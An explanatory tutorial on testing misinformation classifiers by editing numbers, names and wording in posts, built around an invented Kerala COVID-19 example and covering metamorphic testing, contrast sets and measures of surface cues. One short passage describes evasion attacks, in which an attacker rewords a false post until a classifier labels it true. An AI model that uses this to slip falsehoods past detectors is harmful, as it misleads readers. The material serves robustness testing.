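# Testing misinformation classifiers by changing the numbers, names and wording of real posts

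## What the test does and the terms it needs

A misinformation classifier is a program that labels a piece of text, such as a social media post or a news article, as true or false, or as reliable or unreliable. Developers usually judge classifiers by accuracy, the share of labelled posts they get right. Accuracy can mislead because false posts often look different from true ones, and a program can learn those differences without assessing the claims. One way to test for this is to make a small edit to a real post, run the classifier on both versions, and see whether its answer changes when it should and stays the same otherwise.

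An invented post about a state in southern India reads, "Kerala reported 1,204 new COVID-19 cases on 14 July." In this example, the post is true and carries the label "true", but a tester suspects that the classifier labels any post containing an exact figure as true. Each edited copy of the post is called a *variant*, and three variants are enough to test this suspicion.

| Version | Wording | True? | Exact figure? |
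|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Kerala reported 1,204 new COVID-19 cases on 14 July | Yes | Yes |
| Fact-changing edit | Kerala reported 4,204 new COVID-19 cases on 14 July | No | Yes |
| Cue-changing edit | Kerala reported new COVID-19 cases on 14 July | Yes | No |
| Control edit | Kerala has reported 1,204 new COVID-19 cases on 14 July | Yes | Yes |

A *fact-changing edit* makes a true claim false but keeps the suspected cue. If the classifier still labels the claim "true" when the figure is changed to 4,204, its verdict on the original did not depend on the figure being right. A *cue-changing edit* removes or alters the suspected cue without changing whether the claim is true. If removing the number changes the label to "false", the original verdict probably depended on the number being there.

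If editing a suspected cue changes the label, the classifier probably relies on that cue, but some classifiers change their answer after almost any edit. Testers therefore also make a *control edit*, which is similar in size but changes neither the truth of the claim nor the suspected cue. If a control edit such as "has reported" changes the label as often as removing the number does, the classifier is generally unstable, and the tester cannot attribute the change to the number. One post is not enough to show this, so testers use many and summarise the results as a flip rate (how often the label changes) or a pair accuracy (how often the classifier labels both members of a pair correctly).

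Variants can also differ systematically from the posts the classifier is used on, which is called a *distribution mismatch*. For example, hardly anyone posts that a state "reported new COVID-19 cases" without saying how many, and in strict grammar "has reported" does not go with a past date. If the classifier's answer changes, the odd text is a second possible cause.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

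Training starts from a collection of posts that already carry labels. The developer sets some aside, turns each of the others into numbers, and fits a model to them. In logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, a post becomes a vector x with one entry for each word or word pair, and the model computes

P(fake | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where w holds one weight per entry and b is a constant. The fitting procedure adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. Nothing in the formula refers to Kerala's actual case count. A word earns a large weight if it turns up mostly under one label, for whatever reason. Neural networks replace the word counts with something much richer, but in the usual set-up they too are fitted to the labels and nothing else.

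The developer then measures accuracy on the posts set aside, called the held-out set. This can expose a classifier that has only memorised its training posts, but not one that relies on a quirk of the whole collection, because the held-out posts share it.

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a widely used corpus of real and fake news, which contains 21,417 articles from the Reuters news agency and 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The string "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, so a classifier could do very well by looking for that one word. Verma deleted the agency's name, removed duplicate articles, and trained again. The best of the simple models still mislabelled only 68 of 7,766 held-out articles. The two groups still differed in house style, with "said" and weekday names marking the Reuters articles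 and "video" and "featured image" marking the others. When the thousand most predictive words were deleted, a logistic regression's F1 score fell only from 0.981 to 0.926. F1 combines the share of "fake" verdicts that are right with the share of fake articles caught.

Verma next tested the trained models on LIAR, a separate set of short political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. All of them did worse than a rule that always answers "real", which scores 56.35%. Verma acknowledges that the comparison is a little unfair, because LIAR's statements average about 18 words and the news articles about 415. Still, the result suggests that the models had not learned much about truth.

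Such failures can also come from cues subtler than an agency's name. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) used a dataset that gives each article the reliability label of the site that published it. RoBERTa, a pretrained neural language model, reached 96.94% accuracy when they split the articles at random. When they put different sites in the training and evaluation sets, it averaged 80.36% over five splits, with a wide spread between splits. Much of the higher score seems to have come from recognising the site.

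A *surface cue*, also called a shortcut or a spurious feature, is a feature of the text that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the claim true or false. The second half of this definition separates surface cues from other predictive features, but ordinary statistics cannot express it, because a fitting procedure treats all predictive features alike. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) therefore use an idea from the study of causation: roughly, a feature is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. Removing the figure from the Kerala post leaves the post true, so the presence of a figure is a surface cue. The figure's value is not, because changing it can make the post false.

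Cues can be broader than a word. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked at sentiment, style, topic and perplexity (how predictable a language model finds the wording). They built training sets in which a cue went with one label and test sets in which it went with the other. For example, false posts might be mostly negative in tone during training and mostly positive in the test. On Pheme, a collection of rumours from social media, reversing the sentiment cue lowered the score of a classifier built on the language model DeBERTa from 89.7% to 31.0%. The reversal did not lower the score on some other collections, and it raised the score on a few. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether a classifier relies on a given cue.

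Reversing a cue across a whole data set requires enough posts that break the usual pattern, and often they do not exist. Verma points out that the Reuters corpus contains no articles that share a publisher but differ in truth. A rule based on house style would therefore score the same on it as one based on the facts, however much held-out data from that source was used. Editing a post supplies the missing comparison.

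### Reading the post alone, or reading evidence too

The classifiers described so far are all *text-only classifiers*, which label a post from its words alone. An *evidence-based verifier* receives a claim and evidence, and judges whether the evidence supports the claim. *Automated Fact Checking* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2018), a survey of the field, treats the use of evidence as an important distinction between systems. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) also distinguishes fact-checking from stylometry, the analysis of writing style.

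*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes the two steps of a typical verifier. A retriever first picks the most relevant documents from a large store. A second model then compares them with the claim and outputs "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information".

The distinction changes what the Kerala edits can show. If a verifier has the state health department's bulletin for 14 July, which gives the count as 1,204, changing the post's figure to 4,204 should turn "supports" into "refutes". A verifier that misses the change has failed at its job, because it had the evidence it needed. A text-only classifier has no bulletin, and 4,204 looks as plausible as 1,204. Unless it happened to absorb the real count in training, it can get both versions right only by luck. Its failure on the fact-changing edit is almost certain, though still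 worth demonstrating to anyone who takes its label for a fact-check. The cue-changing edit is more informative for this classifier, because it can show which features of the wording the label depends on.

A model given evidence may not use it. To test how well models could do without evidence, Usmanova and colleagues ran several on claims alone. On ClimateCheck, a dataset that pairs social media claims about the climate with scientific abstracts, one of these claim-only models had the highest accuracy of any model, at 61.8%. Language models did worse there with retrieved documents than without them. Poor retrieval explains part of this, since replacing the retrieved documents with ones picked by human annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points across the study. But the claim-only score also suggests that the wording of the claims carries a good deal of information about their labels, which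 a verifier can exploit as easily as a text-only classifier can.

### Where the test comes from

The earliest precursor of this test is a method for checking ordinary software. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) addresses the problem that a tester often cannot tell whether a program's output is right. For example, checking the shortest route a program finds between two points in a large network may be as hard as computing it. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so the tester can swap the two points and run the program again. If the distances differ, the tester knows the program has a bug without knowing the correct distance.

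*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) defines a metamorphic relation as an implication: if the inputs are related in a certain way, the outputs must also be related in a certain way. For the Kerala post, one such relation would be that if the second text is the first without its figure, both must get the same label. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 papers. Several are for fake news, such as that a paraphrase should not change the verdict and that adding or removing a negation should.

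Some of the fake-news relations come from *Metamorphic testing of fake news detection software* (Ma, Towey and colleagues, 2021), which Chen co-wrote. A follow-up, *Exploring metamorphic testing for fake-news detection software* (Miao, Towey and colleagues, 2023), found that a detector's basic accuracy affected the results more when the edits were larger, which is one reason to keep edits small.

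A relation between outputs checks only whether they are consistent, so a classifier that calls every post false will pass any test that only requires the label to stay the same. A test can also report a failure because the tester's relation is wrong, not the model. Cho and colleagues inspected 937 apparent failures by hand and judged only about 60% of them to be real.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into mainstream language research with CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models by their behaviour. CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple examples with known answers, like a unit test in programming. An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the prediction unchanged. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the prediction in a stated direction, or at least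 not move it the wrong way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Cue-changing and control edits are invariance tests, and a fact-changing edit is a directional expectation test with a definite target label.

One of their invariance tests swapped place names in tweets about airlines, for example "Cuba" for "Canada". The sentiment should stay the same, but Google's commercial sentiment model failed in 20.8% of cases. In misinformation detection, replacing "Kerala" with another state's name very likely makes the post false, so an unchanged label would be a failure.

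Kaushik and colleagues introduced the practice of having people rewrite texts until a different label applies. They asked crowd workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and positive into negative, while keeping each review coherent and changing only what was necessary. A neural classifier trained on the original reviews labelled 79.3% of originals correctly but only 55.7% of the revised versions, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. The accuracy of BERT, a larger pretrained model, fell less. Kaushik and colleagues also used the revisions as training data, but the drop in accuracy is the result relevant to testing.

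Their title also introduced the word "counterfactual" to this line of work. Here it means the original text with the smallest edit that makes another label correct. In philosophy, a counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had things been otherwise, but the 4,204 version makes no claim about a world in which more people in Kerala fell ill. Nor does the word mean "contrary to fact", since the counterfactual revision of a false post is a true one. On this strict reading, only the fact-changing edit is a counterfactual, because the cue-changing and control edits don't change the correct label.

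Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had the people who build a data set do the editing instead of crowd workers. These experts make small edits to a test example that typically change its correct label, and the resulting group of texts is called a contrast set. The edits should preserve any accidental patterns in the original, so that a model relying on those patterns gives the old label even when it is no longer correct. They made contrast sets for ten data sets, and model performance fell by up to 25%. Producing a thousand or so examples took only about a week of one person's work, though this varied a great deal between tasks.

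Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of what they do. The best-known use of such examples against a misinformation classifier is the evasion attack. If the classifier correctly rejects the 4,204 post, for example, an attacker tries a synonym, then a different word order, then a typo, and stops at the first change that leaves the claim just as false but makes the classifier label it "true".

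Like an attack, a cue-changing edit keeps the truth of a post constant to test whether the classifier's verdict changes, so a single successful attack and a single failed invariance test can look identical. But the tester chooses a cue in advance, makes the same kind of edit to every post in the sample, and counts all the results, including those where the verdict stayed the same. The attacker searches for an edit that works, usually guided by the classifier's outputs, and discards the failed attempts. A successful attack proves that some rewording works, which a platform worried about determined liars needs to know, but the rewording may exploit an oddity of that one model and that one post. Gardner and colleagues advise against consulting a model's outputs while writing the edits because the examples then drift towards that model's particular weaknesses.

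## Deciding what answer each edit should produce

Before running the classifier, the tester writes down the label each variant should get. For most edits, the tester can decide this by asking whether the edit changes the truth of the post and whether it changes the suspected cue. In the Kerala example, the original post is true, and the tester suspects that the classifier labels any post containing an exact figure as true.

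| | Exact figure still there | Exact figure gone |
|---|---|---|
| Truth stays | Control edit: "has reported 1,204 new COVID-19 cases". Expected label: true | Cue-changing edit: "reported new COVID-19 cases". Expected label: true |
| Truth changes | Fact-changing edit: "reported 4,204 new COVID-19 cases". Expected label: false | Both change: "reported about 4,000 new COVID-19 cases". Expected label: false |

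The top row holds the invariance tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls an edit like the one at the bottom left a "sensitivity test". Such an edit should be roughly the smallest change that flips the true label.

The edit at the bottom right doesn't test whether a classifier uses the real count. The correct label for "about 4,000" is false, but a classifier that labels exact figures true and everything else false would also get it right.

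Replacing "Kerala" with "Texas" can fail in the same way. The edit almost certainly makes the post false, but it also changes the place name. If the training posts about Kerala were mostly true and those about Texas mostly false, the name alone could change the classifier's label. A tester who is only watching for the effect of exact figures may miss this problem, because the figure is still there. Trying ten place names instead of one helps. All ten variants are false, so if the classifier labels only some of them true, the difference can't come from their truth and most likely comes from the names.

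### True posts can become false, but false posts rarely become true

The Kerala post is true because its place, date, disease and count are all correct, so an edit that makes any of them wrong makes the post false. False posts are harder to make true. For example, "5G masts gave 1,204 people in Kerala COVID-19" stays false if you change the number to 4,204 or the place to Texas, and the only number that would make it true is zero.

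Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, tested language models by editing the numbers in real claims from fact-checking sites. They made no false-to-true edits because "falsity can stem from multiple factors". Such an edit is possible when a fact-check supplies the right value, but someone has to confirm that nothing else in the post is wrong. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, avoided this problem for evidence-based verifiers. Their annotators left a false claim unchanged and rewrote the sentence that refuted it to support the claim instead. This method doesn't work for a text-only classifier, which doesn't take evidence as input.

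False posts therefore serve mainly for invariance tests, which skews the totals toward "false". In the main test set of *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026), 1,029 edited claims went from true to false, 3,722 stayed false and only 545 stayed true. A program that always answered "false" would get about 90% of them right. On a Spanish set in which 95.8% of the items were false, an off-the-shelf language model scored 96.44% across all edits, but 73.71% on the true claims that an edit had made false. Even the lower score overstates its performance, because the model gave a readable answer to only 175 of those 717 claims. Testers should report results separately for each combination of old and new label.

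### Edits without an obvious answer

If Kerala reported 1,204 new COVID-19 cases, "about 1,200" is clearly true, while "about 1,300" is arguable. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty used fixed rules for such cases. To make a false "about" claim, they multiplied the original value by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5 before rounding it, which leaves a wide gap between the true and false versions. For numbers written out in words, they added only 10%, so 1,204 would become "one thousand three hundred and twenty-four", which is plainly wrong as an exact count. The 10% rule is less convincing for round numbers. One model treated the difference between $330,000 in a claim and $300,000 in the evidence as minor, and many human readers might too.

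Bounds need a different rule from approximations. If a post says "more than 1,000 cases", changing it to "more than 1,100" leaves it true. If a film took $24.9 million, "about $25 million" is true but "more than $25 million" is false, so a tolerance that suits approximations gives the second claim the wrong label.

Figures also go out of date. Schuster and colleagues built the VitaminC data set largely from Wikipedia sentences before and after a revision, where one version supports a claim and the other does not. The Kerala post gives a day but no year. Readers take the year from the date of posting, which a text-only classifier usually isn't given. The right label can also depend on the verb. If the state later corrects its count, it will still be true that Kerala "reported" 1,204 cases, but "Kerala had 1,204 new cases" may turn out false. The tester should settle on a reference date and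 a source before labelling anything.

VitaminC also supplies a criterion for checking edits that look harmless. Schuster and colleagues count a revision as factual if it changes the label of at least one claim. Replacing "seriousness" with "severity" in a sentence about the outbreak did not count as factual, and neither did listing deaths before recoveries. A control edit should not change the label of any claim either.

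An opinion such as "Kerala is handling the outbreak brilliantly" has no agreed truth value, so changing a detail cannot make it false. If the classifier's labels are "reliable" and "unreliable", the post can still be used in an invariance test. Otherwise it is better to leave it out, as Aarnes and Setty did with claims that fact-checkers had rated "conflicting".

Removing a number needs the most care. Deleting 1,204 from the true post leaves a weaker statement that is still true. Deleting 4,204 from the false version leaves the same statement, so the edit both removes the cue and makes the post true, and the tester cannot interpret the result. Deleting a number to test a cue is safe only if the post is already true or if something other than the number makes it false.

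Hiding a number, as in "Kerala reported #### new COVID-19 cases", is different from deleting it. Nobody can verify the masked claim, but that does not make it false. The correct label is "not enough information", which a classifier with two labels cannot output. Aarnes and Setty instead score such claims as false.

### What a classifier without sources can know

The developer of a text-only classifier could fairly object to the fact-changing edit, because such a classifier cannot tell the right count from the wrong one. Even an ideal reader without the official figures would have to give both versions the same label. That reader would get one version in every pair right, for an accuracy of 50% and a pair accuracy of zero. A classifier that looked only for an exact figure would get the same scores. If a classifier gives both versions the same label, the reason may therefore be the limited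 input rather than a learned cue.

The argument is sound but incomplete. Verma divides a document into the content that bears on its truth and a "provenance signature", meaning the publisher's style and formatting. Changing 1,204 to 4,204 alters the content but not the signature. A classifier that relied on the signature would give the same answer after the edit, but so would one that used only the content, because it would have nothing to check the number against.

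People also have difficulty judging whether a statement is true from its text alone. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, a volunteer who judged machine-written additions to news articles this way reached an F1 score of 0.68, compared with 0.71 for the automatic detector. A second volunteer, who could look things up, reached 0.84. The comparison is rough, with one person in each condition and about 100 examples, but it is consistent with the near-chance results of text-only classifiers when small edits reverse a statement.

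The objection holds for most small edits, but there are exceptions. General knowledge is enough to reject a post claiming that Kerala had 52 million new cases in a day, because that number exceeds the state's population.

The tester has to decide what a classifier's label means before deciding which label each edit should produce. If a platform prints "true" beside a post, readers will assume that something has checked the claim. A classifier that prints "true" beside both the original count and the changed one misleads them about one of the two, whatever the reason, and the fact-changing edit measures how often this happens. If the label instead reads "written like posts from unreliable sites", changing the count should not affect it.

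Some designers deliberately judge form. *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) describes the assumption behind style-based detection, which is that malicious writers use a "special" style to attract readers and win their trust. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *FakeSpotter*, go further and argue that manipulative form is the proper target. A false claim that it is raining in Paris is unlikely to spread or do harm, and their tool, also called FakeSpotter, is meant to find texts that could.

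FakeSpotter uses the language model GPT-4o mini to score each text from 0 to 1 on 19 dimensions, including emotional language, a threatening antagonist, internal contradictions and confusion of correlation with causation. Logistic regression then turns the scores into a risk index from 0 to 100, with one model for texts of up to 80 words and another for longer texts. Both models labelled about 79% of held-out texts correctly.

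For a tool like this, the expected answers are reversed. Raising the count to 4,204 should not change the index, since a wrong number in a neutral sentence is no more manipulative than a correct one. Putting "Wake up, people!" in front of the true post should raise the index. Spitale and Germani expect that manipulative form and falsehood will not always occur together, and FakeSpotter raises an alert when the index clearly conflicts with the language model's direct judgement of whether the text is false or misleading. If the index is high but the model does not flag the text, the post may contain a new falsehood, or it may be true but use manipulative techniques. If the index is low but the model flags the text, the post may be false but have little power to persuade.

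The position is coherent, but FakeSpotter does not fully follow it. Spitale and Germani trained and tested the index on texts labelled true or false, not on measurements of how far the texts spread. One of the 19 scores is the direct judgement of falsehood, which has the third-largest weight in the model for long texts. The verdicts shown to users range from "Very likely true information" to "Very likely misinformation", each with a remark about viral risk. Someone who reads "Very likely true information" beside the 4,204 post will take it as a statement about the count, so the fact-changing edit is a fair test of that wording.

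### When a feature counts as spurious

So far, the tester has decided which cues to suspect. Several researchers have tried to define when a feature is spurious, and we can see where their definitions differ by applying them to two features of a post, the presence of an exact figure and the figure's value.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from the classifier's behaviour. Let Z be a property that should not influence the prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z, with all else fixed. Write f for the classifier. It is *counterfactually invariant* to Z when, whichever two values z and z′ we pick for Z,

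f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) almost everywhere.

"Almost everywhere" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. If Z is the presence of an exact figure, the original Kerala post and the version without its figure form one such pair, and the classifier must give both the same label. Ordinary data do not contain these pairs, which is why edits that approximate them are useful. Ordinary data allow only indirect checks, such as whether predictions are statistically independent of Z. The right check depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, and a classifier that passes it still may not be invariant.

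This definition does not settle which properties ought to be irrelevant. A classifier that ignores digits altogether is counterfactually invariant to the value of the figure, which is a defect in anything that claims to judge truth. Veitch and colleagues leave the choice of Z to the analyst, but they do define one clear case. The association between the label Y and Z is *purely spurious* if

Y ⊥ X | X_Z^⊥, Z

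where ⊥ between variables means independence and X_Z^⊥ is the part of the text that Z does not influence. In words, once we know Z and that part of the text, the rest of the text says nothing more about the label. A news agency's tag could meet this condition. The presence of an exact figure does not, because a post with a figure also contains digits, and the digits may be wrong. This is why deleting the figure was safe for the true Kerala post but not for the false one.

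Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, define spuriousness by frequencies instead of causes. (Gardner was also the first author of the work on contrast sets.) With two labels and features that are either present or absent, a *competency problem* is a task in which

p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every single feature x_i.

They argue that understanding language is a task of this kind, so every correlation between one simple feature and the label is spurious. The word "amazing" may be common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows how negation or sarcasm can reverse it. By this standard, if 70% of the posts with figures are true, the correlation between having a figure and being true is spurious. The same applies to a specific value, such as "1,204", if it appears more often under one label than the other.

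Gardner and colleagues prove, under strong independence assumptions, that edits to a biased data set remove the bias of single features only if an edit changes the label half the time, or if it flips every feature, which is impractical for language. They treat this as a guideline because real edits do not meet the assumptions. In the main test set of Aarnes and Setty (2026), about 19% of the edits changed the label and nine in ten edited claims were false. A model trained on this mix could learn that an odd-looking number means "false".

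*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that the causal and statistical views can disagree in both directions. If reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a favourable review, yet changing the dish does not change the sentiment. Similarly, the presence of a figure in a true post can predict the label even though deleting the figure leaves the post true.

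Conversely, a figure's value can be uninformative by itself even though changing it changes the label. Suppose that on 14 July Kerala reported 1,204 cases and Goa reported 310, and that a data set contains four posts that pair each state once with each number. Two posts are true and two are false. Each state and each number appears once under each label, so neither predicts the label alone, but swapping the number changes the truth of every post. Eisenstein concludes that the harmful correlations cannot be identified from frequencies without knowledge of the subject. A tester therefore needs to know what would make the claim false.

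Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate the two features of the number more directly. Write x_i for a feature, x_−i for the rest of the text, and Y(X_i = x_i) for the label the text would have if we set the feature to x_i. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that changing the feature would change the label:

PN = p(Y(X_i ≠ x_i) ≠ y | X_i = x_i, X_−i = x_−i, Y = y)

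The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to a text with another label would produce the label y:

PS = p(Y(X_i = x_i) = y | X_i ≠ x_i, X_−i = x_−i, Y ≠ y)

Both are then averaged over contexts. A feature's spuriousness is 1 − PS, and any feature with a value above zero counts as spurious. Joshi and colleagues admit that this definition may make every feature of language spurious, so in practice they treat a feature with a high PS as non-spurious.

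When the label is "true", removing the figure from a true post like the Kerala one leaves it true, and adding a figure to a false post rarely makes it true. The presence of a figure therefore has low PN and low PS. Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant, and only irrelevant features are surface cues. The value 1,204 also has low PS, because inserting it would make very few false posts true. But its PN is close to one, because almost any other number would make the Kerala post false, so the value is necessary but insufficient.

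An invariance test can check whether a classifier relies on the presence of a figure, but it would penalise a classifier for responding to the figure's value, which a good one should do. To find out whether a classifier relies on the value alone, the tester has to keep the value and change its context, which introduces new features. Joshi and colleagues show how much such features can matter. They trained RoBERTa-large to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task in which models tend to predict that it does when the sentences share most of their words. On pairs with high overlap where the second sentence did not follow, the model scored 93.6% when the pairs came from the same collection as its training data, but 56.2% on HANS, a set built to expose this tendency. HANS also uses constructions that are rare in the training data, so the lower score may partly reflect unfamiliar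 grammar. Keeping 1,204 and replacing "Kerala" with "Texas" carries the same risk, because the classifier may be reacting to the new name.

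## Finding the surface cues worth testing

A post has too many features to edit one by one, so the tester needs a short list of likely cues before writing any variants. The best place to start is the description of how the training posts were collected. If the true posts came from one kind of source and the false posts from another, anything that distinguishes the two kinds of source will also predict the label.

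### Where the true and false posts came from

*Fighting an Infodemic* (Patwa, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) released 10,700 English-language posts about COVID-19, which were used in a 2021 competition. The 5,600 "real" posts are tweets from 14 official or verified accounts, such as those of the World Health Organization and the Indian Council of Medical Research. A person read each tweet and kept it if it contained useful information "such as numbers, dates, vaccine progress, government policies, hotspots". The 5,100 "fake" posts came from fact-checking sites and social media.

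This procedure makes numbers a cue for "real", because health agencies publish counts every day and the annotators favoured tweets containing numbers. The fake posts were not chosen that way. The ten most frequent words in the real posts include "cases", "tests", "number", "total", "reported" and "confirmed", while the list for the fake posts includes "trump", "says" and "video". Real posts are also longer, averaging about 32 words against 22 for fake posts. The number cue is not perfect, since one fake post includes a date in its claim that hotels in India will close until 15 October 2020.

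A support vector machine, another simple classifier that gives each word a weight, reached an F1 score of 93.32% on this data. It probably could not learn "contains a figure" directly, because it treats every number as a separate word and most exact counts are rare, but it could learn the words that surround figures. The Kerala post has "reported", "new" and "cases", which are all among the ten most frequent words in the real posts and remain when the figure is removed. A tester should therefore use separate edits to test the figure and the vocabulary of case reports. Otherwise, the label might stay the same only because the other cue was enough to produce it.

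The labels need checking too. Ng, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Written and spoken corpus of real and fake social media postings*, had research assistants recheck 6,420 of these posts. They judged at least two thirds of the fake ones to be misclassified or duplicates, and after cleaning they kept 888 fake posts and 2,161 real ones. Some of the discarded posts were satire, such as "God Has Coronavirus". Others were opinions, were too vague to judge, or had nothing to do with the pandemic. Some were warnings against false claims, such as a post reporting that the WHO advised against eating cabbage to prevent COVID-19.

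The warnings matter most for the test because if a true warning is labeled "fake", the tester will record the wrong expected answer for the original and every variant. Such posts also suggest testing debunking language as a cue, since a classifier trained on them could learn to associate it with "fake".

Testing a classifier on a second data set about the same subject can show whether there are surface cues to look for. In *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, Bang, Ishii and colleagues (2021) trained a large version of RoBERTa on the posts that Patwa and colleagues had collected. It reached a weighted F1 (the average of each label's F1, weighted by its number of posts) of 98.13% on the held-out posts, but only 33.65% on another set of COVID-19 tweets. None of the 20 combinations of model and training method they tried scored above 38.18% on that second set.

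The second test set had only 172 real tweets and 28 fake ones, but the errors followed a clear pattern. Over repeated runs, the model caught 99% of the fake tweets and recognised only 20% of the real ones. A program that always answered "real" would have been right 86% of the time. A model that had learned to call official-sounding bulletins real and everything else fake would probably make these errors, since ordinary people rarely write like a health ministry. The errors don't prove that the model learned this, because the annotators of the second set used a different question to decide what counted as false.

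Bang and colleagues also retrained the model on only 64 posts drawn at random. It still scored 89.09% on the original test set, and its score on the other tweets rose to 45.45%. A model can't learn much about COVID-19 from 64 posts, so whatever separates the two labels must be easy to pick up. The experiment takes almost no effort to repeat on another data set, but it does not identify the cue.

### Measuring how strongly a cue goes with a label

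Once there is a list of suspects, the tester can count. For any feature, let *a* and *b* be the numbers of real and fake posts that have it, and *c* and *d* the numbers of real and fake posts that lack it. The odds of "real" are a/b among posts with the feature and c/d among the rest. The *odds ratio* divides the first by the second:

OR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad / bc

A value of 1 means the feature doesn't help predict the label. A value above 1 means the feature is associated with "real", and a value below 1 means it is associated with "fake".

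The cleaned COVID-19 posts provide a small example, because Ng and colleagues recorded the platform that each post came from.

| | Real | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| Posted on Twitter | 2,099 | 221 |
| Posted elsewhere | 62 | 667 |

The odds of "real" are 2,099/221, or about 9.5, on Twitter and 62/667, or about 0.09, elsewhere, which gives an odds ratio of about 102. Even after the cleaning, the platform strongly predicts the label. A text-only classifier doesn't receive the platform as an input, but hashtags and post length may reveal it.

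The same calculation works for a word, a name or a pattern of digits. But a search for any digit in these posts will also match the "19" in "COVID-19". Because that term is common under both labels, the matches will hide the effect of real figures. It is better to exclude the disease's name and count exact totals, percentages and dates separately.

Sometimes one of the four counts is zero. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 75 data sets and found several such cases. In TruthSeeker2023, a large collection of tweets, the word "Harris" appears in 2,584 false tweets and no true ones. "Biden" appears in 10,620 false tweets and 44 true ones, while "Trump" appears in more true tweets (6,229) than false ones (3,651). A zero count makes the odds ratio zero or infinite, and a common remedy is to add 0.5 to all four counts.

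Counting also helps avoid suspecting a cue merely because it has misled classifiers elsewhere. Wan and colleagues reversed a sentiment cue on Pheme, but that cue was strong only because they had selected the training posts to make it so. True and false posts in Pheme as a whole have much the same tone, which an odds ratio would quickly show.

### Names, and how their ties to labels change

Names of people, places and companies are obvious cues to test, since a collection of posts about one scandal may contain hundreds of false posts naming the same person. *Generalizing to the Future* (Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) examines this in news posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. Among posts mentioning Donald Trump, the share that were fake rose from 3% of 29 posts in 2010–2017 to 67% of 144 in 2018. Over the same periods, the share fell from 73% to 27% for posts mentioning Hong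 Kong, and rose from none of 8 to 89% of 95 for posts mentioning the footballer Lionel Messi.

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how common fake posts were overall. In the earlier period, 51% of the posts naming Beijing were fake, compared with a quarter of all posts. Beijing was therefore a cue for "fake", with an odds ratio for "real" of about 0.3.

The published figures imply that 28 of the 7,660 real posts and one of the 2,561 fake posts in the earlier period mentioned Trump. The odds ratio is (28/1) / (7,632/2,560), or about 9.4. In 2018 it is about 0.12, so the name had switched from a fairly strong cue for "real" to a strong cue for "fake".

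The first estimate rests on a single fake post, so it is very uncertain. The standard error of the logarithm of an odds ratio is approximately

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

which gives a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 69 for the earlier period. For 2018 the interval is much narrower, from 0.08 to 0.17. A tester who ranks thousands of words by odds ratio alone will find the top of the list full of rare ones, so it makes sense to rank by the cautious end of the interval, or to require a minimum number of posts.

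Zhu and colleagues also proposed a correction, called ENDEF, which trains two models side by side. One is an ordinary fake-news detector that reads the whole post and produces a raw score r_P. The other sees only the list of names and produces a score r_E. During training, the combined prediction is

ŷ = σ(0.8 r_P + 0.2 r_E)

where σ is the same function that turned a score into a probability in logistic regression. An extra penalty pushes the name-only model to predict the labels as well as it can by itself. The idea is that it will absorb whatever the names alone can predict, which leaves the detector less reason to learn it. When the system is in use, it discards r_E and relies on σ(r_P).

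They applied the correction to five detectors, training on posts up to 2017 and testing on posts from 2018. Macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the two labels, rose by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points on Weibo and by 0.1 to 1.1 points on GossipCop, an English collection with much longer articles. On ten months of data from a working detection system in 2021, macro F1 rose by 0.57% to 2.57% in relative terms, although the accuracy of one detector fell slightly.

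These improvements are real but modest, and they may not come entirely from correcting for names. The method also deletes or masks random words and names during training, which can help a detector for other reasons. The correction doesn't remove all of a name's influence either, because the detector still reads the names in the text. A gain of two points therefore doesn't show how much of a detector's score depends on names.

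### Training a model on the cue alone

An odds ratio measures one feature at a time, but several weak cues can add up to a strong one. A *cue-only model* measures their combined strength. The tester trains a classifier on only the suspected cues, then compares its accuracy with guessing. For the COVID-19 posts, the inputs could be whether the post has an exact figure, whether it has a date, and how many words it has. About 52% of the posts are real, so always guessing "real" would be about 52% accurate. A much higher score would mean that these three features can predict the labels without the text of the claim.

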